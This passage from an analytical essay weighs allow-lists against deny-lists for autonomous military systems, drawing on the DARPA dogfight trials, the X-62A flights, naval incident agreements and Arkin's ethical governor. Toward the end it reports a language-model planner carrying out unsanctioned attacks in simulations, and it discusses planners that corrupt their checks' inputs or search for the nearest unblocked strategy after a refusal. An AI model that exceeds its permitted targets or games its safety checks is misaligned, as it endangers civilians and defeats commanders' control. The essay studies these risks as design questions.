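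This edition of the manual is two years newer than the contest, but the Center for Public Integrity describes similar limits, which it says prevent accidents and keep pilots from flying into the debris of an aircraft they have just shot down. Its statement that pilots normally may not "directly face off" is a little too broad, at least for the 2022 rules. Those forbid head-on gun attacks but allow two aircraft to approach head-on, and instruct each to pass to the right if it safely can.

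The contest evidently left the agent free to attack in this way, so it was not evading a prohibition. According to Verdict, the human pilot said afterwards that the AI was not limited by the doctrine taught to fighter pilots. Pilots follow some rules because a manual requires them and others because they want to survive, but neither reason applies to a simulated aircraft unless a programmer builds it in.

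It is less clear how well the tactic would have worked in a real aircraft. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, warned that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" in the simulation, according to The Next Web (2020). The agent also had perfect information, which a pilot in combat does not. A ban on head-on gun attacks would give up a real advantage if the agent won through accurate aim, but little if it won through a flaw in the simulation, and the 5–0 score is consistent with both explanations. Training rules also serve a different purpose from combat rules. In war, especially with an uncrewed aircraft, a commander might accept a risk of collision that no instructor would accept in an exercise.

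### The X-62A flights

DARPA then moved from simulation to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, in its Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA (2023) reports that agents from four organisations flew it, including one from Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. The first flight was in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA (2024) calls the tests the first of this kind in the air.

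This time the training rules applied. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department statement that the team trained and tested the agents for compliance with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones, clear avenues of fire, collision avoidance and the aircraft's flight limits. The team did this "in advance of formal verification methods". It therefore relied mainly on training and testing, rather than a mathematical proof like the one behind a shield, to show that the agents would follow the rules.

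Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents practised in billions of simulations, where the software rewarded them for doing the right thing and corrected them for doing the wrong thing. At first the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, but the developers added these before live flights began. A deny-list written for human pilots might well have omitted such limits too, because pilots already know that too tight a turn can damage the aircraft.

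The team also had safeguards outside the agents: two safety pilots who could independently disengage the AI with a switch, and a safety trip system on the aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, that system's design lets engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. These safeguards work like the run-time monitor, with trained pilots as the trusted controller. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

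The flights began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined closing speed, which would have left them just over a second from a collision if they had been on exactly the same line. The distance is still four times the manual's usual minimum. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, which is harder to reconcile with the Air Force's figure.

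Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said the agents had not violated the training rules, according to The Debrief. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* attributes the same claim to DARPA. The school and DARPA ran the tests and do not appear to have published the data. The claim is believable because the safety pilots had a direct interest in noticing any violation, but it covers few flights, 21 in total by the Air Force's count. Even if each flight independently had a 13 per cent chance of a violation, all 21 would be clean about one time in 20.

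The chance was not constant, because the team made more than 100,000 lines of software changes over those flights. Defense One (2024) reports that the team could also switch between versions of an agent in the air. The record is therefore better evidence that the test process kept the aircraft within the rules than that any one agent would. There is also no public measure of how much the rules reduced performance. DARPA's programme manager declined to give the results of the dogfights, citing classification, so outsiders cannot compare them with Heron's 5–0 win.

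In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced flights in which an AI agent on the X-62A handled a missile-evasion scenario (The Aviationist, 2026). In April the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using live infrared data to track another aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). A parallel series of tests that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to manoeuvre sets because it included enhanced safety rules that prevent autonomous vehicles from violating limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler doesn't describe how the rules work or how often they intervened. The same tests put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft, which is a good reason to have limits that don't depend on how a particular agent was trained.

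The next upgrade will add a radar. In a 2024 request to industry, quoted by The Aviationist, the Air Force wanted software to be able to control the radar directly, including in experimental combinations of modes that no human could use. Each combination would add to the action space, as the heavy missile did for the patrol aircraft.

### Moves that add up to an attack run

A manoeuvre set that permits each move separately also permits every sequence of those moves, as the lists of single actions do. With k moves to choose from at each of T steps, there are k^T sequences, so 10 moves over 6 steps give a million.

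Suppose the patrol aircraft wants a clear photograph of a foreign frigate. Its manoeuvre set permits each of the following moves.

| Move | Planner's reason | What the frigate's crew may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Turn towards the ship | Better camera angle | The ship is its target |
| Descend to 50 metres | Get below the cloud | It is hiding from radar |
| Accelerate | Arrive before dark | It has begun an attack run |
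| Switch on a laser rangefinder | Measure the distance | It is aiming a weapon |

Before the aircraft makes any of these moves, the crew might think there is a 1 per cent chance that it means to attack. Suppose each move is three times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. One move raises the crew's estimate to only about 3 per cent, but all four raise it to 45 per cent if the crew treats them as independent. Treating them as independent is a mistake here because the harmless aim of taking a photograph explains all four, but the crew may have less than a minute to think of that explanation.

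Crews face this problem with human pilots too. On 12 April 2016, two Russian Su-24 jets made 11 low passes near the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. US officials estimated that one pass came within about 30 feet of the ship. The US military described the passes as a simulated attack profile, even though the jets carried no visible weapons. Russia's defence ministry said its pilots had followed all the safety rules. The ship did not fire. A rule based only on whether a jet was armed would have permitted all 11 passes.

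A designer can prevent such a run with a rule about states or a rule about sequences. A state rule might keep the patrol aircraft at least 5 kilometres from any warship. This rules out every close attack run, including ones nobody has imagined, and the software only has to check the distance. However, it also rules out close photographs, even when the aircraft approaches slowly at the frigate's invitation.

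A sequence rule can be more selective, for instance by allowing no more than two of the four moves in the table within five minutes. Drafters don't have to check every sequence to write one. Suppose that one of 10 moves is a turn towards a ship, and a rule allows at most two such turns in 6 steps. The rule forbids 15,850 of the million possible sequences, and the software only needs to count the turns.

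This turns a sequence rule into a state rule, with the count as part of the state. Alshiekh and colleagues use the same method for their water tank, which holds 100 litres and has a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield records how recently the valve moved. It prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. But each added memory multiplies the number of states to check, and even this small tank led to 602. A single shield that counted approaches to each of 20 ships separately, with three possible counts for each, would need about 3.5 billion combinations of counts. Separate counters would need much less computation, but the designer would then have to make sure that obeying one rule never forced the aircraft to break another.

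Sequence rules also leave gaps. If the limit is two approaches an hour, the aircraft can make 48 in a day, and a planner whose objective rewards approaching may make the third as soon as the hour is up, which is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy. Three aircraft with separate counters can make six approaches in an hour while each obeys the rule. The frigate's crew would see six approaches and might not know or care that they came from different aircraft. A shared counter would fix this only while the aircraft could communicate.

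The U.S. Air Force manual uses both kinds of rule. Its minimum distances and altitudes are state rules. Its limits on turning are closer to sequence rules, because they depend on what the aircraft has already done. In one kind of night exercise, for example, the defending fighter's turns may add up to no more than 540 degrees. The manual also sorts manoeuvres into categories, from "unlimited" down to "non-maneuvering", and pilots who are unsure which category applies must use the more restrictive one. But where the manual doesn't clearly define a situation, it allows "sound aircrew judgement", which a designer cannot simply copy into software.

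### Agreements between navies

Navies have written lists of forbidden behaviour for each other as well as for themselves. After a series of collisions and near misses in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to stay well clear of each other. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. Aircraft may not simulate the use of weapons against the other side's ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects dangerously close to them.

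The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 Pacific navies adopted in April 2014, has a similar list. It extends the provision against aiming weapons at other ships to cover fire-control radars, and it also discourages the harmful use of lasers. Unlike the 1972 agreement, it is voluntary. Both are deny-lists of provocative acts, combined with general duties of caution.

Some provocations have fallen outside such rules. On 12 February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and USS Caron in the Black Sea. The 1972 agreement's rules on keeping clear applied on the high seas, but the American ships were inside the 12 miles of territorial sea that the Soviet Union claimed, so the rules did not straightforwardly apply. Protection depended on location, as it did with the town boundary, which stopped protecting anyone when the patrol aircraft lost its position.

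On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an underwater glider, a small uncrewed vehicle that the American survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to recover off the Philippines. China and the United States had both adopted the 2014 code, but its list of acts to avoid did not mention seizing an uncrewed vehicle. The Pentagon instead argued that the seizure was unlawful because the glider was US government property and immune from seizure. China claimed that its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering shipping. It returned the glider five days later. Seizing a crewed boat would have been a much graver act, and the code's drafters probably had little reason to consider the seizure of uncrewed vehicles.

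Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement, in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would set expectations for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, to reduce the risk that a machine's unexpected reaction starts a crisis. States do not appear to have adopted such an agreement.

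The existing lists would need rewriting for this purpose. The 1972 agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans preferred to leave this to good seamanship. Software needs a more exact rule than "well clear", and an agreed distance of, say, 500 metres would be easy to build into a shield. However, a planner that benefited from crowding a rival could then stay at 501 metres all day, which a captain bound by good seamanship would find harder to justify.

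Each side would also find it hard to check the other's software. A navy can measure how close a drone comes and, after enough encounters, estimate how it usually behaves, but a software update could immediately make those observations out of date. An agreement could instead focus on conduct that others can observe, such as distance, speed, lights and the pointing of weapons. The 1972 agreement already provides a way to deal with disputed conduct by requiring the two sides to meet every year to review how it is working. A version for autonomous systems could use such meetings to add newly discovered provocations to the list, but only after at least one crew had faced each of them.

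## Combining both lists, and what to do when no entry fits

A designer can use an allow-list to set the outer limit of what a machine may do, and a deny-list to remove dangerous exceptions. If W is the allow-list and D the deny-list, the permitted set is W − D, and an action on neither list stays forbidden. The commander could let the patrol aircraft use any weapon on board against its five target types, then prohibit large warheads on the two approaches over the town. That prohibition covers the heavy missile as well as the bomb.

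Each list makes the other easier to write. The permission can be broad, and the prohibitions need to cover only the harmful actions within it. For example, pylons are not one of the five target types, so no prohibition has to mention them. But the combination keeps a weakness from each list. The aircraft still can't warn the ferry, and the prohibition would not cover a new weapon that endangered the town with burning fuel instead of a large warhead.

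States have considered a similar structure for a treaty. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes one tier that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and uses, and another that would place limits and requirements on the rest. Unlike W − D, this structure would by default allow a weapon that nobody foresaw, if it met those limits and requirements.

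### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied both lists to lethal force in a design he calls an "ethical governor". He and two colleagues built a prototype around 2009 with US Army funding. The governor is separate software between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out.

It examines only lethal actions. Before it checks either list, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, someone must have assumed responsibility, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. The governor then applies prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, which come from the rules of engagement. Each is a logical statement that is true or false in the current situation. The robot may fire only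 if

(not F₁ and not F₂ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

so every prohibition must be false and at least one obligation must be true.

| | No prohibition applies | A prohibition applies |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation applies | May fire, if the expected damage is acceptable | Holds fire |
| No obligation applies | Holds fire | Holds fire |

The obligations work as a stricter allow-list than usual, because each entry describes a target that the robot must attack, not just one that it may attack. The robot will not attack a lawful target that no obligation covers. The governor does not check non-lethal actions in this way, so it would not stop the patrol aircraft from jamming the harbour radar that guides the ferry.

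Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The researchers had set its control software to attack every enemy it identified, so the software proposes a strike. One prohibition applies whenever an identified target is near a cultural landmark. The cemetery counts as one, so the governor blocks the strike and reports which rule it applied.

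In the other scenario, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition covers the convoy, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, so the governor searches for a place to release a weapon. It rejects points from which a bomb would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects, or the flats, where the harm would exceed the limit for this target. It selects a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

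The taxi is in danger because of numbers that are in neither list. The governor rates each target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and a table sets the most civilian damage the governor will accept at each level: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The convoy is at level 2. The researchers describe these values as purely hypothetical, but in a real system someone would have to decide how many deaths count as "low".

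The order of the search also affects which weapon the governor selects. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the release point that does the least damage, and tries a less effective weapon only if that damage is still too high. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of success against a small convoy but can harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. Once the governor finds an acceptable release point for the bomb, it doesn't evaluate the missiles. Firing all four missiles would succeed 59 per cent of the time, if their chances of success are independent, and would probably spare the taxi. A commander who preferred to use the missiles would have to change the search or forbid the bomb.

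All of this presupposes reliable perception. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledge that this is a major assumption, but they believe robots will eventually be able to identify targets accurately, and estimate their own uncertainty, despite the fog of war. The demonstrations were simulations, so they tested the logic without testing this assumption. If a Patriot battery in 2003 had had a governor that relied on the battery's own labels, the governor would have let it fire on the Tornado. The aircraft was labelled as an incoming missile, so the governor would have found an obligation to stop it and no prohibition.

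Missing evidence can also keep a prohibition from applying, as it did when the patrol aircraft lost its position. If the cemetery is not on the map, the governor never generates the statement that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition is presumably not triggered and the strike goes ahead. A designer could require confirmation that no protected site lies within the blast area, but the robot would then hold fire wherever its map was incomplete.

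There is no public evidence that US forces adopted the design. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project. He also described sending a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Such a record would be useful because the prototype's rules allow operator overrides.

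### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission constraints

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School in California limit a robot's whole mission instead of each shot. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, they objected that earlier approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or built into one robot's design in a way others could not repeat. The second objection applies less to Arkin's governor, which he and his colleagues describe as largely a bolt-on component.

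In the school's method, a mission is a short set of goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, and the orders name the next goal for each outcome. One example gives an uncrewed submarine five goals: search area A, take a sample there, search area B, meet another vehicle in area C and go to the recovery point. Each constraint applies to some or all of the goals. For instance, the submarine must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. If it is about to break a constraint, the current goal ends in an exception. An exception in area A sends the submarine straight to the meeting in area C.

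The goals are an allow-list, the constraints are a deny-list, and the exceptions lead to fallback actions. When Arkin's prototype blocked an attack, the robot resumed its mission. Under the school's method, the drafters must decide beforehand what the robot should do next.

An operator can check a short plan completely. A plan with five goals and three outcomes per goal has 15 transitions and at most 243 combinations of outcomes. With twenty goals, it would have about 3.5 billion combinations. The early version of the method therefore kept plans short and banned loops. Later missions needed loops, for example to keep searching until the robot found something, so each loop needs a condition that ends it.

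*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) applies the method to four naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, protecting a merchant ship from pirates, and patrolling around a naval force. In the patrol mission, an enemy makes a warship's signals appear to come from a hospital ship. Robots that react to the signals alone attack the hospital ship, which is a war crime according to the report. In a second version, the robots compare the signals with other information and need a person's permission to use lethal force. They do not get it, so they report the alert and search for the real enemy.

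The scenario is a good argument against automatic counterattack, but it does not measure how often the safeguard would work, because the researchers chose both outcomes. Their other checks mostly test whether orders are complete and consistent, and orders based on a wrong map can still pass. They say they still need to demonstrate the method for all the missions. The missile maker Raytheon, where Wu works, funded the study.

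### Fallback actions

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) lists deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls that people need over autonomous weapons. Brutzman and colleagues write that where communications may fail, the human controller has to choose default behaviours in advance. The best default depends on how much time the machine has.

| Fallback | When the radio link fails | When a missile is ten seconds away |
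|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Usually safe, though the target may escape | Leaves the missile to hit |
| Withdraw | Can restore contact, but abandons anyone the machine was protecting | Usually too slow |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to return, but uses fuel and makes the machine easier to find | Does nothing to stop the missile |
| Ask a human | Impossible until the link returns | Works only if someone is already watching |
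| Defend itself | Unjustified if a lost link is the only sign of danger | May work, but a wrong label can kill friends or civilians |

Suppose a missile is 3 kilometres from a ship and flying towards it at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in ten seconds. If the ship's defences need four seconds to stop it, six seconds remain for a decision. An operator who is already watching the screen might answer in time, but one who has to open a message and study a picture almost certainly won't. Withdrawing is no better, because even the patrol aircraft, which is faster than any ship, covers only 600 metres in ten seconds.

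A lost link usually leaves more time, so a designer can arrange several fallbacks in order. The patrol aircraft could hold fire at once, circle for five minutes in case the link returns, then fly home by an approved route. Without the time limit, it could circle until it ran out of fuel. Brutzman and colleagues list conditions that should end a repeated task, including a deadline, low power, damage and a possible danger to friendly forces.

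An enemy can exploit a predictable fallback. If the aircraft flies home whenever it loses its link, an enemy can drive it away from the coast with one cheap jammer. The commander could reduce the enemy's gain by letting the aircraft keep taking photographs and suspending only its permission to attack. Letting it attack more freely would also make jamming less attractive, but then a radio fault could trigger an attack.

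Self-defence is the hardest fallback to limit. US units may defend themselves whatever else their rules forbid, but an uncrewed machine has less to protect. Arkin argues that a robot should value civilian lives above its own existence. On his view, the patrol aircraft should let itself be shot down if it could survive only by endangering a fishing boat. This reasoning does not extend to an uncrewed vessel that is shielding a crewed ship, because people could die if the vessel were lost.

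A designer can also set different rules for stopping an attack and for retaliating. A ship might be allowed to shoot down an incoming missile but need a person's approval to strike the launcher. This would protect the hospital ship, because false signals give the machine nothing to shoot down.

### Attack and defence

Holding fire is usually safer in attack than in defence because an attacker can normally choose when to strike. If the patrol aircraft declines to strike a radar tonight, the commander can often try again tomorrow, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken strike. A defender has to respond when the enemy attacks, and a ship that waits ten seconds may lose its only chance to defend itself.

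There are exceptions on both sides. Waiting to attack is dangerous if the target is a launcher about to fire on a town, and acting in defence can be disastrous if the threat is not real. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, also in the Gulf, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

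Rules can contribute to inaction as well. Brutzman and colleagues write that the rules of engagement hindered the destroyer USS Cole's response to a suspicious small boat in Yemen in October 2000. The boat was carrying a bomb. A crew can question a rule that doesn't fit the situation, even if they have little time, but an autonomous defence system will follow it.

### A rule for choosing the default

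A commander can compare the two defaults by their expected losses. Let q be the chance that the needed action is missing from the allow-list, and L the resulting loss. Let r be the chance that a planner under a deny-list picks a harmful unlisted option, and H the harm. If L and H are in the same units, she should prefer the allow-list when

qL < rH

The numbers below are invented.

| | q | L | qL | r | H | rH | Better default |
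|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned attack | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Allow-list |
| Ship defence | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Deny-list |

The ship's allow-list has a gap half as often as the attacker's, but each gap is 20 times as harmful because the ship could be sunk. The allow-list is the better choice in the planned attack unless r is below 0.5 per cent, but in ship defence only if r is above 5 per cent.

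A machine that both attacks and defends can use a different default for each. Over one attack and one defence, the average loss is 5.5 with an allow-list for everything, 4 with a deny-list for everything, and 2.5 with an allow-list for attack and a deny-list for defence. The software must then reliably determine whether it is attacking or defending, because an enemy could try to provoke it into using the looser defensive rules.

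The rule compares two finished lists and, unlike the delegation models described earlier, gives no guidance on which entries to include. It also leaves out harm from actions on the allow-list. Because it compares only averages, a commander who could not accept even a small chance of hitting a hospital might reasonably choose the allow-list when the rule favours the deny-list.

### Search power and measurement

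A planner that searches more widely has more chances to find a harmful option. Suppose each unlisted option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being both harmful and attractive enough for the planner to choose it. If the options are independent and the planner examines n of them, the probability r that it finds at least one such option is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Unlisted options examined | r | rH, if H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
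| 20 | 2% | 2 |
| 200 | 18% | 18 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 86 |

In ship defence, where qL is 5, the allow-list becomes the better default once the planner examines more than about 51 unlisted options. A software update that only made the search faster could therefore change which default is better. The formula probably exaggerates the increase, because a wider search also finds more acceptable options, some of which will outscore the harmful ones. How much this helps depends on how well the planner's objective matches what the commander values.

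Both probabilities are hard to measure. The value of q depends on situations that nobody foresaw, so drafters cannot simply count them. A record of blocked actions helps, but it includes only what the planner proposed. If the patrol aircraft's planner never proposed contacting ships, the record would not show that the list lacked a warning to the ferry.

Testers can estimate r by running the planner under a deny-list in simulation. But a simulation contains only the objects its builders put in, so if they left out pylons, the trials cannot show whether the planner would strike one. Estimating the rate of rare events also takes many trials. Sixty patrols without a gap are consistent with a q of almost 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that r is below 0.5 per cent would take about 600 trials without a harmful choice, and testers would have to start again after a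 major change to the planner. Peacetime trials may also miss whatever an enemy does differently in war.

Rough ranges are sometimes enough to choose between the lists. Suppose that in the planned attack q is between 0.05 and 0.15, and r is between 0.01 and 0.05. Then qL is at most 0.75 and rH is at least 1, so the allow-list is better across these ranges. In ship defence, a q between 0.02 and 0.10 puts qL between 2 and 10, while rH is between 1 and 5. These ranges overlap, so the commander would need better evidence, or an operator who watches the defences and can intervene.

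### Who may change the lists

Someone must be able to add a missing entry. A junior commander can usually remove a permitted attack from the list without much danger, but adding one should require someone more senior because a mistaken permission may kill people. Arkin's design keeps rules from the law of war in a long-term store that requires "two-key permission" to change, and the rules for a particular mission in a short-term store. When a system is used for defence, removing a permission can be as deadly as adding one, so both changes need careful approval.

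The machine should not extend its own permissions. The UN expert group's draft addressed this concern by requiring human intervention for significant changes to mission parameters. Even a useful suggestion from the planner should wait for a person's approval, because the planner is set up to favor whatever raises its score.

Approval has to come while the entry is still useful. Suppose ferries will spend two days evacuating the town, and the patrol aircraft needs permission to broadcast warnings to them. The entry would reduce expected harm by 0.5 per patrol during the evacuation, but it would add 0.1 per patrol for as long as it stayed on the list, because the enemy could locate the aircraft by its broadcasts. At three patrols a day, the entry would reduce expected harm by a net 2.4 over the two days. A ten-day review would end eight days after the evacuation did.

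If an officer instead approves the entry within an hour and nobody removes it, the gain is gone eight days after the evacuation ends. Over the rest of the year, the entry causes a loss of about 109.

Emergency entries easily become permanent because an unneeded permission causes no trouble until the planner misuses it. The officer who wrote the entry may have moved to another post, and whoever deletes it risks blame if the need returns. Staff may also copy the last mission's list, including the emergency entry, to save time.

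The simplest remedy is an expiry date. The evacuation entry could lapse after 48 hours unless someone with the usual authority renewed it, and its author would have to record why it was needed. If the aircraft loses contact and can't receive a message deleting the entry, it can still apply the deadline using its own clock.

Changes sent by radio also need protection from forgery. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures to confirm who sent an order, and a shared ledger of messages to reveal any that are missing. They point out that missing even one message can invalidate the actions that follow. For example, an aircraft that missed a message withdrawing permission could make an attack that its commander had already forbidden.

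### Instruction and enforcement

A designer can give a list to the planner as an instruction or enforce it with a separate check. A language model planner told to "attack only radars" could misunderstand the instruction, give it too little weight or ignore it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than the company's previous models. To enforce the list, separate software controls the release of weapons and rejects any command whose target is not on it. Arkin's governor and the shields described earlier work this way.

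Enforcement works only if the planner cannot change the list, the checking software or its inputs. If the planner labels each target and the check relies on those labels, a lorry labelled "radar" will pass. Separate sensors help if their errors are independent. If the planner and the check each mislabel 5 per cent of lorries as radars, independent errors mean that both will mislabel only 0.25 per cent. If they share one camera and one classifier, both will mislabel the same 5 per cent, and the check will catch none of those errors. Arkin's governor can draw on outside intelligence, but much of its evidence comes from the robot's own perception.

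Instructions are still useful, because some limits are too vague for a separate check. "Do not frighten fishing crews" has no exact test, but a language model might follow it reasonably well. Instructions also save time, since a planner that hasn't been given the rules may keep proposing forbidden strikes and leave the aircraft circling.

However, each time the check explains a refusal, it helps the planning software find the nearest strategy that isn't blocked. Arkin's governor tells the software which constraint blocked an attack so that it can make a new plan. In the cemetery scenario, the new plan might be to look for a different target, or to wait until the soldiers are just far enough from the graves that the prohibition no longer applies, while mourners are still among them. A designer could limit this search by allowing one new plan after a refusal and then requiring the fallback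 action, but this could also stop the aircraft from finding an acceptable plan on its third attempt.
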